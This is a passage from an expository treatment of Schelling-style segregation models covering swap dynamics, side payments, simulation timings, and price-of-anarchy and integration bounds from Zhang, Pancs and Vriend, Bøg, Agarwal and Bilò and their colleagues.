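The theorem describes what happens after unlimited time, so its relevance depends on how fast the process runs. Zhang measured how long towns on the 100 × 100 grid took to reach a set level of segregation from a random start. With β below 2, they never reached it, because mixed arrangements far outnumber segregated ones and towns stay mixed when the mix of neighbours matters little. At β = 4, they always reached it fairly quickly. The time needed kept falling until β was about 40, then hardly changed.

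Larger neighbourhoods sped the process up. With eight neighbours, towns segregated in less than half the time they needed with four, and with twelve they were slightly faster still. Zhang's explanation is that agents with only four neighbours differ less from one another, so a random pair is less likely to gain from swapping. The effect must reverse at some point as neighbourhoods grow, because if everyone is everyone's neighbour, no swap changes any neighbourhood.

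These times are for random starts, where many profitable swaps are available immediately. A town that has settled into stripes can leave them only through mistakes, which are swaps that leave the pair worse off. In the 30 × 30 simulation, a swap between a typical black agent and a typical white one left the pair 0.3 worse off. They would accept such a swap about once in 21 chances at β = 10 and about once in 160,000 at β = 40. A large β makes the theorem exact, but it also slows the town's approach to the outcome the theorem predicts, so a partly segregated pattern could last for a very long time.

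Bøg found that complete segregation can take extremely long to arise on a ring. The agents in this model move one at a time, by squeezing in between two others, and they like having one neighbour of each type best. A ring of 20 took an average of about 310,000 rounds to segregate completely, with one turn per agent in a typical round. On a ring of 40, no run of the simulation reached complete segregation within a billion turns. Even when a ring of 100 started completely segregated, with a low rate of mistakes, it spent less than 1% of the time in that state.

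These figures are a poor guide to Young's and Zhang's models because a segregated town is harder to break up by swapping. In Bøg's model, a red agent who strays into a blue block creates mixed places on either side, and other red agents eagerly move in. With swaps, each of these red agents would need a blue partner willing to live among red agents, and the two together would be worse off.

The other feature is how quickly small runs disappear. Bøg points out that a randomly chosen agent is more likely to come from a large run than from a small one, so small runs tend to grow back, which delays their disappearance. Bøg argues that the same delay applies to Young's model, but it should be much weaker with swaps, because only agents at the ends of runs can trade without a loss, and a long run has two ends, just as a short one does.

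### What side payments contribute

Agents in Zhang's model can pay each other, as households can to some extent when they exchange homes through a market. These payments allow two kinds of swap that the strict rule would forbid, since it requires both agents to gain.

The first kind involves two agents who are both in a local minority, one much more so than the other. In the example with 2 and 3 like neighbours, the blue agent's utility doesn't change, so it would refuse the swap under the strict rule. With Z = 1 and M = 0.5, both agents gain only if neither is twice as far below four like neighbours as the other.

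In the second kind of trade, one agent is in a minority and the other in a majority. Suppose a red agent with 1 like neighbour trades with a blue agent who has 5. The red agent ends up with 3 like neighbours and gains 0.5, while the blue agent ends up with 7 and loses 0.25. The red agent can pay enough to make both better off, but without a payment the blue agent always refuses such a trade.

Agents who like mixing can sort themselves even without payments. Under the strict rule, both agents must gain from a swap, so their joint gain is positive and the swap reduces the number of mixed pairs. The early swaps on the checkerboard, between agents with three like neighbours each, need no payment. Payments let swaps depend on a single quantity, the joint gain, which always matches the change in mixed pairs, and the long-run formula relies on this. Without payments, fewer swaps are possible, and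 agents who make no mistakes may stop at a more mixed arrangement.

Payments also explain why Z doesn't matter in the formula. If Z is very large, even a small departure from the ideal mix makes an agent much worse off, so one trader may have to pay the other a large sum. Zhang assumes that they can always agree on the sum at no cost. If they couldn't, a strong taste for mixing would block many swaps, though not those between agents in equally small minorities.

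### What happens when agents move alone

Pancs and Vriend (2003), in *Schelling's Spatial Proximity Model of Segregation Revisited*, also studied agents who want an even mix, but let each agent move alone to the best available place. Agents on a grid move to empty squares, and agents on a ring squeeze in between two others. The study compared several preferences:

- a threshold preference with τ = 1/2
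- a lopsided peak, where utility is highest at an even mix, falls partway as the agent's own type increases, and drops to 0 as soon as the agent is in a minority
- a symmetric peak, where a majority and a minority of the same size are equally bad

On a ring of 20 agents with four neighbours on either side, all three preferences led to two solid blocks in every one of 1,000 runs. Pancs and Vriend proved that the long-run outcome is the same on rings of other sizes. Under the two peaked preferences, every equilibrium on the ring gives all agents an even mix, but the agents never settle into one. The ideal places in a divided ring are at the two borders. Each agent who gets a turn squeezes in at a border and pushes another agent away from it, so the agents keep moving but the blocks survive.

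This depends on agents choosing the best place, whereas Bøg's agents accept any improvement. If they make no mistakes, the number of runs stays the same once everyone has a like neighbour. Swapping also prevents the squeezing, since an agent can take a place at the border only if the occupant leaves.

On the grid, the results depended on whether the preference was lopsided. Pancs and Vriend put 4,000 agents of each type on a 100 × 100 board, leaving 2,000 squares empty. The random start had just over 2,000 clusters. After 50 million turns, about 4 clusters were left under the threshold preference, 12 under the lopsided peak and 1,700 under the symmetric peak. On a 5 × 5 board, the average shares of like neighbours ended at 80%, 73% and 50%, in the same order, compared with 47% on random boards. Changing the order of moves or letting the board wrap around did not alter this pattern.

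According to the abstract of a later version of *Schelling's Spatial Proximity Model of Segregation Revisited*, encouraging openness and tolerance may not produce integration. The grid results support this only if people still dislike being in a minority more than being in a majority. Most of the segregation disappeared when they disliked both equally.

### Which preferences would keep the town mixed?

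In Zhang's formula, if M is 0, living only among one's own type is as bad as living only among the other, and every swap between agents who live apart has a joint gain of 0. All arrangements are then equally common in the long run, and almost all of them are well mixed. Most agents still don't get the ideal mix. In a random town where each agent has eight neighbours and the two groups are equal in size, only about 27% of agents have exactly four like neighbours, and average utility is about 0.73, where the ideal is 1.

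If M were negative, agents would prefer having only unlike neighbours to having only like ones, and the long run would favour as many mixed pairs as possible. Agents would then have fewer like neighbours than is ideal. With eight neighbours, this leads to patterns such as the alternating single rows, where each agent has just two like neighbours.

Integration can also last if β is small enough, because people then choose their homes mainly for other reasons. In the 2011 paper, Zhang named the two changes that could undo segregation in the United States: people becoming less averse to the other group's neighbourhoods, and race mattering less in housing choices.

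In some models, a few unusual agents can be enough to undo segregation. Bøg added "social activists", who also like an even mix best but would rather live only among the other type than only among their own. With a single activist on the ring and no agents making mistakes, the only lasting arrangement was one in which everybody had one neighbour of each type. A red activist leaves a long red run and settles in the middle of a long blue one. A red agent with only red neighbours then moves in next to it, and both have a mixed neighbourhood. The process repeats until every run is two agents long.

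Mixing can take a long time. When activists made up a tenth of the agents, a ring of 20 needed 640 rounds on average to finish mixing, and a ring of 100 did not finish within ten million turns, though it became fairly mixed. When everyone also made occasional mistakes, at least two-thirds of the ordinary agents had one neighbour of each type 92% of the time.

The activists' success depends on moving alone. To leave a red run by swapping, a red activist needs a blue partner willing to live between two red agents, and the partner loses exactly as much as the activist gains. A red agent who wanted to follow would need another blue partner, and that pair would be worse off.

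*Schelling Redux* (Dokumacı and Sandholm, 2007) studies a single neighbourhood that people can leave for areas inhabited only by their own group, and where they move without a swap partner. It finds that if people dislike areas that are too uniform, the neighbourhood can become integrated from any starting point. In a town where people must swap, this dislike helps only if it brings M close to 0, because as long as M is well above 0 and β is large, the town is still most likely to be split into two blocks in the long run.

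## How much welfare can a swap equilibrium lose?

If agents have graded preferences and the two types are equally numerous, swapping can stop at about half the best possible welfare, but not much lower. If one type is rare, or if there are three or more types, the town can lose nearly all of that welfare.

On a ring of n agents, half red and half blue, arranged in alternating blocks of two (R R B B R R B B and so on), each agent has one neighbour of each colour. Graded preferences therefore give each agent a utility of 1/2, for a total welfare of n/2. No swap is profitable, as on the ring of eight agents that came to rest after one swap, so this is a swap equilibrium. If the same agents formed one red block and one blue block, only the four agents at the two borders would have an unlike neighbour, and welfare would be n − 2.

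The small blocks are wasteful only under graded preferences, as the table of social welfare shows.

| Preference | Blocks of two | Two large blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold (τ = 1/2) | n | n |
| Graded | n/2 | n − 2 |
| Single-peaked (straight sides, peak at 1/2) | n | 4 |

The small blocks satisfy everyone at a threshold of 1/2 and are ideal for agents who want an evenly mixed neighborhood. From here on, agents have graded preferences.

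Game theorists measure the loss by dividing the best possible welfare by the welfare of an equilibrium. The best possible welfare is the highest that any imposed arrangement could achieve, even if there is no practical way to find that arrangement. A ratio of 1 means nothing is lost, and a ring of 100 in blocks of two has a ratio of 98/50, or 1.96. The price of anarchy uses the worst equilibrium in each game, and the price of stability uses the best. Each is the largest such ratio across a class of games, excluding games with no equilibrium. Agarwal and colleagues applied both measures to swaps and jumps.

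### Too little clustering

On a regular graph, welfare is a count of same-type edges. If every place has d neighbours, each same-type edge adds 1/d to the utility of the agent at either end, so welfare is 2/d times the number of such edges. The best arrangement is the one with the most same-type edges, and an equilibrium falls short of it because the agents have clustered too little. (Somebody who valued mixing for its own sake would rank the arrangements the other way round.)

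Bilò and colleagues worked out the exact price of anarchy for the ring. If each type has at least two agents, every agent in an equilibrium has a like neighbour, because an agent without one could always find a swap partner at the border of another block. Every block therefore has at least two members. Each border between blocks lowers total welfare by 1, so the worst equilibrium splits the smaller group into as many blocks as possible. With b agents in the larger group, its welfare is b, or b + 1 if the smaller group has an odd number of agents. The loss is small when the minority is small, because a small minority can't form many blocks. On a ring of 100 split 80 to 20, the highest possible welfare is 98 and the worst equilibrium has 80, a ratio of about 1.2.

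Small blocks can also form a swap equilibrium in two dimensions. For example, a grid that wraps around can be coloured in two-by-two blocks that alternate like a chessboard. Each agent then shares its type with two of its four neighbours or, if diagonal neighbours count, with four of eight, because three are in its own block and one is diagonally across the corner. All utilities are 1/2 and nobody can gain by swapping, but on a large grid two solid blocks would give nearly twice the welfare. For flat rectangular grids with four neighbours, Bilò and colleagues proved that the price of anarchy is exactly 2.

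On any regular graph with two types, the optimal welfare can't be much more than twice the welfare of a swap equilibrium. Suppose there are r red and b blue agents, with at least two of each, and let u be the lowest utility of any red agent in an equilibrium. Let D be the sum, over all red agents, of the share of their neighbours who are blue. The corresponding sum for blue agents is also D, because each edge between a red and a blue agent adds 1/d to both sums, where d is the degree of the graph.

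1. No red agent has a share of unlike neighbours above 1 − u, so D is at most r(1 − u).
2. Blue agents who are not neighbours of the worst-off red agent must have a utility of at least 1 − u, or the two would swap. Their share of unlike neighbours is therefore at most u.
3. The worst-off red agent has d(1 − u) blue neighbours, whose shares can each be higher by 1/d. So D is at most bu + (1 − u).
4. As u rises, the bound in step 1 falls and the bound in step 3 rises. They meet at u = (r − 1)/(n − 1), so D can never exceed rb/(n − 1).

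Social welfare is n − 2D, so at a swap equilibrium it is at least n − 2rb/(n − 1). This bound equals the average welfare of a random arrangement, in which each neighbour of a red agent is blue with probability b/(n − 1). On a regular graph, then, no swap equilibrium has lower welfare than the random average. With equal numbers of each type, the ratio of optimal welfare to equilibrium welfare is at most 2 + 2/(n − 2).

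### One agent in the wrong place

The ratio can be very large if some places have far more neighbours than others. In a star, one central place is connected to all the others, which have no other neighbours. Agarwal and colleagues put n − 2 red agents and two blue agents on a star, with one of the blue agents in the centre.

With 100 agents, the central blue agent has one like neighbour out of 99. The other blue agent has utility 1, and all 98 red agents have utility 0, so welfare is about 1.01. If a red agent held the centre, the 97 red agents on leaves would each have utility 1, and welfare would be about 98. But the central blue agent won't swap, because moving to a leaf next to a red agent would lower its utility from about 0.01 to 0, so welfare stays about 97 lower than it could be. On a star with n agents, two of them blue, the ratio of the higher welfare to the lower is n − 3.

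The loss can't be much worse than this if the map is connected and each type has at least two agents, because every equilibrium then has a welfare of at least 1. If every agent has a neighbour of its own type, each has a utility of at least 1/n, and these add up to at least 1. Otherwise some agent has utility 0, and some agent of the other type must have utility 1, or the two would swap. The bound can fail when a type has only one agent. If the only blue agent is at the centre of the star, every agent has utility 0 and the ratio is infinite.

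The possible loss depends on how unequal the two groups are. If the larger group has b agents and the smaller has o, with one of the smaller group in the centre, the ratio on the star is (b − 1)/(o − 1). Bilò and colleagues proved an upper bound of the same order, b/o, for all connected maps. The table compares the ratio and the bound for 100 agents.

| Split | Ratio on the star | Upper bound for any map |
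|---|---|---|
| 2 and 98 | 97 | 99.5 |
| 10 and 90 | 9.9 | 11.1 |
| 25 and 75 | 3.1 | 4.2 |
| 50 and 50 | 1 | 2.04 |

A small minority therefore causes almost no welfare loss on a ring but a large loss on a star, where one of its members can be everybody's neighbour.

### Why equal numbers limit the loss

Agarwal and colleagues first showed that the price of anarchy is at most 4 in balanced games, which have equally many agents of each type. Bilò and colleagues lowered this bound to 3 by pairing off the agents. Their proof uses the fact that, in any equilibrium, the utilities of a red agent and a blue agent who are not neighbors add up to at least 1.

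1. Match red agents with blue agents who are not their neighbours, making as many pairs as possible. Each pair has a combined utility of at least 1.
2. Suppose x red and x blue agents are left over. Every one of these red agents must be a neighbour of every one of these blue agents, since otherwise another pair would have been possible. So each leftover agent has at least x neighbours.
3. Now pair the leftover agents with each other. For next-door neighbours, the required sum is lower by 1/d, where d is the smaller of their two degrees. Since d is at least x, each of these pairs has a combined utility of at least 1 − 1/x.
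4. The x leftover pairs together fall short by at most 1, so the welfare of all n/2 pairs is at least n/2 − 1.
5. Even the best arrangement has a red agent living next to a blue one, because the map is connected. Each of the two has a utility of at most 1 − 2/n, so the best possible welfare is at most n − 4/n.

Dividing the two bounds gives a ratio of at most 2 + 4/n, which is 3 for four agents and falls towards 2 as n grows. A check of the few connected maps with four places shows that no welfare is lost on any of them, so the maximum ratio is at most 8/3, the bound for six agents.

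The worst example Agarwal and colleagues found with equal numbers of each type has a ratio of 667/324, or about 2.06. It has nine red and nine blue agents. A hub is joined to nine leaves and to one member of a group of eight places that are all neighbours of one another. Red agents hold the hub and the group of eight, and blue agents hold the leaves. The eight red agents in the group each have utility 1, the one on the hub has 0.1, and every blue agent has 0, for a total of 8.1. If the red agent on the hub traded places with a blue agent on a leaf, welfare would rise to 16.675. But the red agent's only neighbour would then be blue and its utility would fall to 0, so it won't trade.

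With 18 agents, the upper bound from the pairing argument is 2.22, while the ratio for the ring of small blocks stays below 2. This gap shrinks as the town grows, because the upper bound falls toward 2 and the ring's ratio rises toward 2.

The guarantee is weaker if some agents refuse to move. Agarwal and colleagues describe a line of four agents, which are, in order, an immobile red agent, an immobile blue agent, a mobile red agent and a mobile blue agent. Both mobile agents have utility 0. If they swapped places, the blue agent would have 1/2 but the red agent would still have 0, so the red agent has no reason to agree. Welfare here includes only the mobile agents' utilities, so the ratio of the best welfare to the equilibrium welfare is infinite. If the two types have equal numbers of immobile agents and equal numbers of mobile agents, with at least two mobile agents per type, the price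 of anarchy is between 8/3 and 4.

### When only neighbours can swap

Restricting swaps to next-door neighbours can only add equilibria, so the worst equilibrium can be worse. On regular graphs, the extra loss is modest. Bilò and colleagues found that the price of anarchy for local swaps is 2 + 1/α, where α is half the number of neighbours per place, rounded down. The price of anarchy is therefore 3 when each place has two or three neighbours, 2.5 with four and 2.25 with eight. On large flat grids, it is about 2.5 with four neighbours and at most about 2.25 with eight.

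A two-row grid whose columns alternate between red and blue shows how a ratio of 3 arises. Away from the ends, every agent has one like neighbour, in the other row, and two unlike ones. If two unlike neighbours traded places, each would still have one like neighbour, so neither gains from the swap. Average utility is about 1/3, whereas separating the agents into one red block and one blue block would bring it close to 1. If agents could trade at a distance, a red and a blue agent from different parts of the grid could each go from one like neighbour to two, so the pattern would not be an equilibrium.

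(Bilò and colleagues list 2 + 1/α as the value for unrestricted swaps on regular graphs too. But in their example only neighbours have no reason to trade, while distant agents do, and the bound of 2 + 2/(n − 2) above rules out such a ratio in a large balanced town.)

On irregular maps, local swapping can lead to very large welfare losses even when there are equal numbers of each type. Bilò and colleagues showed this with two stars that share a leaf. For example, with 50 agents of each type, the hubs could have 48 and 49 leaves of their own.

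- A red agent holds the first hub, and blue agents hold its 48 leaves.
- A blue agent holds the second hub, and red agents hold its 49 leaves.
- A blue agent holds the place between the hubs.

Only the agent between the hubs and the one on the second hub have a like neighbour. Their utilities are 1/2 and 1/50, so welfare is 0.52. Welfare would rise to about 99.5 if the agents on the two hubs traded places, but local swaps don't allow this because the two are not neighbours. Bilò and colleagues proved that the ratio in a balanced game can be of order 2n with local swaps, compared with about 2 if agents can trade at any distance.

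Large welfare losses come from leaves, the places with only one neighbour. If every place has at least two neighbours, the ratio of optimal welfare to equilibrium welfare is at most 2(1 + (Δ + 1)/(δ − 1)), where Δ is the largest number of neighbours and δ the smallest. This bound doesn't depend on the size of the town. For Schelling's checkerboard, where each place has 3 to 8 neighbours, the bound is 11, which is far from tight on large boards.

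### Three types and a trade that takes three

Once there are three types, balance no longer limits how much welfare a swap equilibrium can lose. Agarwal and colleagues described a balanced town, with two agents of each type, that is in swap equilibrium although every agent has utility 0. For three types, the map is a triangle of inner places, each with one outer place attached.

| | Corner 1 (inner, outer) | Corner 2 (inner, outer) | Corner 3 (inner, outer) |
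|---|---|---|---|
| At rest | red, blue | blue, green | green, red |
| After a rotation | blue, blue | green, green | red, red |

The inner red agent wants to live next to the red agent on the outer place of corner 3. To do so, it must take the inner place of that corner, where a green agent lives. The green agent wants the inner place of corner 2, where a blue agent lives, and the blue agent wants the inner red agent's place. All three want to move, but no two of them want each other's places.

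The outer agents can't find partners to swap with either. The outer red agent would gain from moving to any place next to the inner red agent, such as the outer place of corner 1. But the blue agent there would have to move to the outer place of corner 3, whose only neighbour is green, so it would gain nothing. The same is true of every other possible swap.

Yet if the three inner agents all moved one corner around the triangle at the same time, each outer agent's utility would rise from 0 to 1 and each inner agent's from 0 to 1/3, for a total welfare of 4. The price of anarchy is therefore infinite, because the best possible welfare is positive and the worst equilibrium has welfare 0. The same construction works for any larger number of types, with a longer cycle in place of the triangle.

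With two types, no such deadlock can occur between agents who live apart, because their gains from a swap are always equal. If there is a third type, agents who can swap only in pairs may miss an improvement that requires three of them to move.

### What a single empty place changes

Agents who jump don't need a partner, which restores the guarantee for any number of types. Agarwal and colleagues find that in a balanced game with k types, a connected map, and at least two agents of each type, the price of anarchy for jumps is between 2k − 1 and 2k.

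The proof uses one empty place that has an occupied neighbour. Suppose half of the agents around it are red, a third blue and a sixth green. Any red agent from elsewhere could jump there and get a utility of 1/2. In equilibrium, every such red agent must therefore already have at least 1/2, every such blue agent at least 1/3, and every such green agent at least 1/6. With t agents of each type, the total utility is at least t(1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6) = t. Agents who already live next to the empty place could not count themselves as neighbours after the move, which lowers this bound to t − 1 at worst.

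The best possible welfare is kt, so the ratio is at most kt/(t − 1). This is 2k for two agents of each type but only about 1.1k for ten. One vacancy is enough for the argument, because any agent can move into it. In a full town, an agent can take another's place only if the occupant would prefer the agent's current place.

For the lower bound, Agarwal and colleagues used two agents of each type and a centre with many arms, some one place long and others two. In the best arrangement, each pair of like agents occupies its own long arm, and every agent has utility 1. But if the agents fill the centre and the short arms, the centre is the only occupied place next to any vacancy, so only an agent of the central agent's type could have a like neighbour after moving to one. With three types, the six agents then have a total welfare of 1.2, compared with 6 in the best arrangement, a ratio of 5.

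Letting agents jump to empty nodes doesn't prevent large welfare losses when one type is rare. A star with one empty leaf still has a loss of order n, because an agent of the rare type can occupy the centre in equilibrium, as it can under swaps.

### Even the best equilibrium can fall short

Agarwal and colleagues proved that the price of stability on a regular graph is 1 for any number of types. Every profitable swap adds same-type edges, and the arrangement with the highest welfare already has the most possible, so it is an equilibrium.

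On other maps, agents may swap out of the assignment with the highest welfare. Agarwal and colleagues showed that the price of stability for two types is at least 4/3, using a tree whose size can vary. One version has 21 red and 21 blue agents. Its root is connected to 19 leaves and two middle places, each with ten leaves.

In a very good arrangement, red agents hold the root and its 19 leaves, one more red agent holds a leaf of the first branch, and blue agents hold the rest of both branches. The red agent on the branch has utility 0. It soon finds an agent to swap with, and the swaps can go as follows.

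| | Social welfare |
|---|---|
| Start | 40.6 |
| The leftover red agent swaps with the blue agent in the middle of branch 2 | 31.0 |
| The red agent on the root swaps with a blue agent on a leaf of branch 2 | 12.1 |
| Nine red agents on the root's leaves swap with the other nine blue agents on branch 2 | 31.4 |

In the first swap, the blue agent raises its utility from 10/11 to 1 and the red agent from 0 to 1/11. This swap leaves the ten blue agents on the leaves of branch 2 without their only like neighbour, and the second swap does the same to the 19 red agents around the root. The remaining swaps undo most of these losses, and the process ends with ten red agents on the root's leaves with no like neighbour.

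No equilibrium of this town has welfare above 32. As the tree grows, the ratio of the good arrangement's welfare to the best equilibrium's approaches 4/3. The game is balanced, so the pairing argument also applies, and the price of stability for large balanced games must lie between 4/3 and about 2.

For jumps, Agarwal and colleagues found a balanced town with two types where the ratio is 34/33. They report that Kanellopoulos and colleagues later raised this lower bound to about 2.

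### How bad are typical outcomes?

The price of anarchy depends on the worst equilibrium of the worst town, however unlikely agents are to reach it. On a d-regular graph, there is good reason to expect a better outcome. The worst equilibria have about as much welfare as a random arrangement, and every profitable swap raises welfare by at least 4/d. A balanced town that starts at random therefore begins with about half the best possible welfare on average, and profitable swaps can only increase it.

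The estimate can be more exact for a ring where each agent has one neighbour on either side. If coin tosses decide the types, about a quarter of the agents start with no like neighbour, and welfare is about n/2. When trading stops, every agent has a like neighbour. A swap that adds two same-type edges can give at most four agents their first like neighbour (either one trader and three bystanders, or two adjacent traders and two bystanders), and a swap that adds four can do so for at most six. Trading must therefore add at least one same-type edge for every two agents who started without a like neighbour, or about n/8 edges in total. Each new edge raises welfare by 1 on this ring, so the final welfare is at least about 5n/8, whatever order the agents trade in. The ratio of optimal to final welfare is then at most about 1.6, compared with nearly 2 for the worst equilibrium.

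Agents placed in blocks of two all the way round the ring can thus stay there, but they will hardly ever reach that arrangement from a random start. The estimate does not apply directly to larger neighbourhoods, where an agent can have some like neighbours and still want to swap.

On irregular maps, the starting point matters in a different way, because profitable swaps can lower welfare. The 42 agents on the tree would have done better not to trade. Most of the extreme ratios arise only with a hub whose neighbours have few or no other neighbours, or with a type that has very few members. Such hubs are rare among houses, which usually have a handful of neighbours each, but they are more plausible if the "places" are positions in an organisation, where one manager may be the only contact of many people.

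Social welfare is a sum over agents, so the ratio also does not show how the loss is divided among them. In the balanced town with a ratio of 2.06, eight of the nine red agents have only red neighbours, while none of the nine blue agents has a blue neighbour.

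## How much mixing is lost, and do agents who want mixing restore it?

Agents with graded preferences can settle into an arrangement where almost nobody lives next to another type, even on maps where everybody could. Agents who want unlike neighbours avoid that outcome if they swap places and there are equal numbers of each type, although each agent may still live next to only one of many other types.

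Agarwal and colleagues measure mixing by the degree of integration, which is the number of agents with at least one neighbour of another type. They call these agents exposed. An agent with one unlike neighbour out of eight counts as much as an agent with four, so the measure can rank arrangements differently from social welfare, whether agents want similarity or a mix. The table shows this for a ring of 100 agents, 50 of each type, each with one neighbour on either side.

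| Arrangement | Exposed agents | Welfare, graded preference | Welfare, single-peaked preference (peak at 1/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict alternation | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Blocks of two | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Two large blocks | 4 | 98 | 4 |

Under graded preferences, the arrangement with the highest welfare has the fewest agents living next to someone of the other type. Under single-peaked preferences, if agents don't count themselves as part of their neighborhood, alternating the two types gives every agent a neighbor of the other type but leaves none of them satisfied.

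Welfare and integration can also both be high. Suppose a map has two groups of 50 places, and each place neighbours all the others in its group and exactly one place in the other group. If red agents fill one group and blue agents fill the other, all 100 agents are exposed. Each still has 49 like neighbours out of 50, so welfare under graded preferences is 98. Agarwal and colleagues left open whether one can compute the arrangement with the highest welfare for a given degree of integration.

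Maximising integration alone is hard when one type is rare, because each agent of the common type needs one of the few rare agents as a neighbour. Bilò and colleagues proved that, even when every place has exactly three neighbours, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a result within a certain constant factor of the maximum unless P = NP.

### When agents prefer their own type

Under graded preferences, swapping can end with as little mixing as the map allows. In a full town on a connected map, each type must have at least one exposed agent, since otherwise it would be cut off from the other types. With k types and n agents, the number of exposed agents is therefore between k and n, so the price of anarchy, measured by the degree of integration instead of welfare, is at most n/k.

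Agarwal and colleagues showed that this bound is exact, using a tree whose root has k middle places below it, each with the same number of leaves. Each of the k types fills one branch, and one extra agent of the first type holds the root. Only the agent on the root and the middle agents of the other k − 1 types are exposed. No swap is profitable, because an agent who moved into another type's branch would have no neighbour of its own type. Yet if the middle agents all moved one branch along, everybody would be exposed. With 101 agents, the ratio is 50.5 for two types and 20.2 for five, and it falls only because each additional type adds one more exposed middle agent to the segregated arrangement.

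With two types, this tree has no good equilibrium, which makes the bad one matter more. Suppose each branch has a middle place and 49 leaves, and there are 51 red and 50 blue agents.

1. **The two middle agents must differ in colour.** If both are blue, each branch has a red agent on a leaf, because there are too many reds to fit on the root and one branch's leaves. A red agent on a leaf of branch 1 has utility 0. It can swap with the blue agent in the middle of branch 2, which has a red neighbour. The red agent gains a like neighbour, and the blue agent gets a leaf whose only neighbour is blue. The same argument works if both middle agents are red.
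2. **The root must be red.** Suppose it is blue, with a red agent in the middle of branch 1 and a blue one in the middle of branch 2. The other 50 red agents don't fit on the 49 leaves of branch 1, so one of them is on a leaf of branch 2 and has utility 0. If it swaps with the agent on the root, its utility rises to 1/2 and the blue agent's rises from 1/2 to 1.
3. **The branches must be solid.** The remaining 49 red agents exactly fit the leaves of the red branch. If a blue agent is on one of those leaves, a red agent must be on a leaf of the blue branch, and a swap takes both from 0 to 1.

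So in every equilibrium, only the red agent on the root and the blue agent in the middle of its branch are exposed. Agarwal and colleagues thus proved that the price of stability for integration is n/2 with two types, the same as the price of anarchy. This result is due to the map, since on the ring of 100, the blocks of two are an equilibrium that exposes every agent.

Jumping can remove even the last contacts between the two colours. On a line of five places, with two red and two blue agents who have graded preferences and can jump to the empty place, the only equilibrium is red, red, empty, blue, blue, or the same with the colours exchanged. If an end place is empty, the agent next to it is joined there by the other agent of its colour, which leaves at least one unlike neighbour behind and then has only a neighbour of its own colour. If the second or fourth place is empty, the agent at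 the nearest end has no neighbours, and the other agent of its colour jumps in next to it. If the middle place is empty but the pairs are mixed, some agent can gain by jumping there.

Nobody is exposed in the equilibrium, but everybody would be in the order red, blue, empty, red, blue, so the ratio is infinite. Agarwal and colleagues gave a version of this example for every number of types. A single vacancy guarantees a minimum welfare in balanced jump games, but here it lets the types separate completely.

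### When agents want a mix

Bilò and colleagues studied single-peaked preferences under the strict swap rule, without the mistakes and payments in Zhang's model. As before, Λ is the share agents like best, utility is 0 at shares of 0 and 1, and agents include themselves when calculating the share.

Counting the agent itself in its share has a large effect here. With eight neighbours, an agent surrounded by its own type has a share of 9/9 and utility 0, while an agent surrounded by the other type has a share of 1/9 and positive utility. So an agent would rather be the only one of its type in its neighbourhood than have no unlike neighbours, which is the opposite of what Zhang's agents prefer. A red agent deep inside a red block and a blue agent deep inside a blue block therefore both gain by trading places.

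In an equilibrium, therefore, at most one type can have unexposed agents. Everybody in one group and at least one agent in the other are exposed, so if the smaller group has b members, at least b + 1 agents are exposed. The price of anarchy for integration is then at most n/(b + 1), which is below 2 when the groups are equal in size but can be large when b is small. Some maps reach this bound.

On the tree with 101 agents, at least 51 are exposed in every equilibrium, compared with two under graded preferences. If the peak is at 1/2, there is also an equilibrium that exposes all 101. In this equilibrium, a blue agent is in the middle of the first branch with red agents on its leaves, a red agent is in the middle of the second with blue agents on its leaves, and the last red agent is on the root. Every agent on a leaf has the ideal share of exactly 1/2, so it refuses every swap. The other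 three agents have no profitable swap among themselves.

### Why the position of the peak matters

Swapping always ends if Λ is at most 1/2 and no two places differ by more than one in their number of neighbours. The reason is easiest to see on a regular graph with eight neighbours and a peak at 1/2. Suppose an agent's neighbourhood of nine, which includes the agent itself, contains s agents of its own type. If an agent of the other type from outside the neighbourhood takes its place, the newcomer will have 10 − s agents of its own type there, counting itself.

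| Old occupant's number, s | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer's number, 10 − s | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Old occupant's distance from 4.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Newcomer's distance from 4.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |

If s is at least 6, the newcomer is exactly one step closer to an even mix than the old occupant was; otherwise the newcomer is no closer. Both traders can therefore gain only if they have the same s and it is at least 6. Each swap leaves both traders with fewer like neighbours, so the number of same-type edges falls. Next-door neighbours would only exchange utilities, so they never trade. Bilò and colleagues proved that on all these nearly regular maps, swapping stops after at most m swaps, where m is the number of edges.

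A peak above 1/2 can make agents undo this mixing. For example, on a ring of six places with three agents of each colour, each agent's share is 1/3, 2/3 or 1, and it likes 2/3 best and 1 least.

| | Places 1 to 6 | Share of each trader |
|---|---|---|
| Start | B B B R R R | |
| Places 2 and 5 swap | B R B R B R | 1 → 1/3 |
| Places 2 and 3 swap | B B R R B R | 1/3 → 2/3 |
| Places 5 and 6 swap | B B R R R B | 1/3 → 2/3 |

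The agents are back in two solid blocks, shifted by one place. Every way of placing three red and three blue agents on this ring matches one of these rows after rotating or reflecting the ring, so there is no equilibrium. Agents surrounded by their own type want to move, and once they do, the outnumbered agents want to regroup.

On bipartite maps, an equilibrium always exists when the peak is exactly 1/2. A map is bipartite if its places can be divided into two sides so that every edge runs from one side to the other, as in trees and in flat grids with four neighbours. Placing the smaller group, say blue, entirely on the larger side gives an equilibrium in which no two blue agents are neighbours. A red agent who swapped with a non-neighbouring blue agent would have only red neighbours and utility 0, so it refuses. A blue agent and a red neighbour can't both gain by swapping either. The ten-agent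 tree that can never settle under graded preferences therefore has an equilibrium when the peak is 1/2, with the five blue agents on five of the six leaves.

Agents may not reach such an equilibrium by swapping. Bilò and colleagues built an irregular map on which agents with a peak at 1/2 can repeat the same loop of profitable swaps forever, even though an equilibrium exists. As of 2022, nobody knew whether every map has an equilibrium when the peak Λ is at most 1/2.

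### How good is the best equilibrium for agents who want a mix?

On a regular graph with equal groups, where each agent has d neighbours, some equilibrium exposes everybody if the peak Λ is between 1/(d + 1) and 1/2, inclusive. The arrangement with the fewest same-type edges is such an equilibrium. If it left a blue agent unexposed, some red agent would have a red neighbour, and swapping the two would reduce the number of same-type edges, which is already minimal. On bipartite graphs with Λ = 1/2, the best equilibrium exposes at least half as many agents as the best arrangement, and Bilò and colleagues proved that no better guarantee is possible.

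On other maps, agents who want a mix may leave the places where they do most for integration. In one example with the peak at 1/2, ten central places are all neighbours of one another, and each also has ten leaves and a side street of two places. Ten agents are blue and 120 are red.

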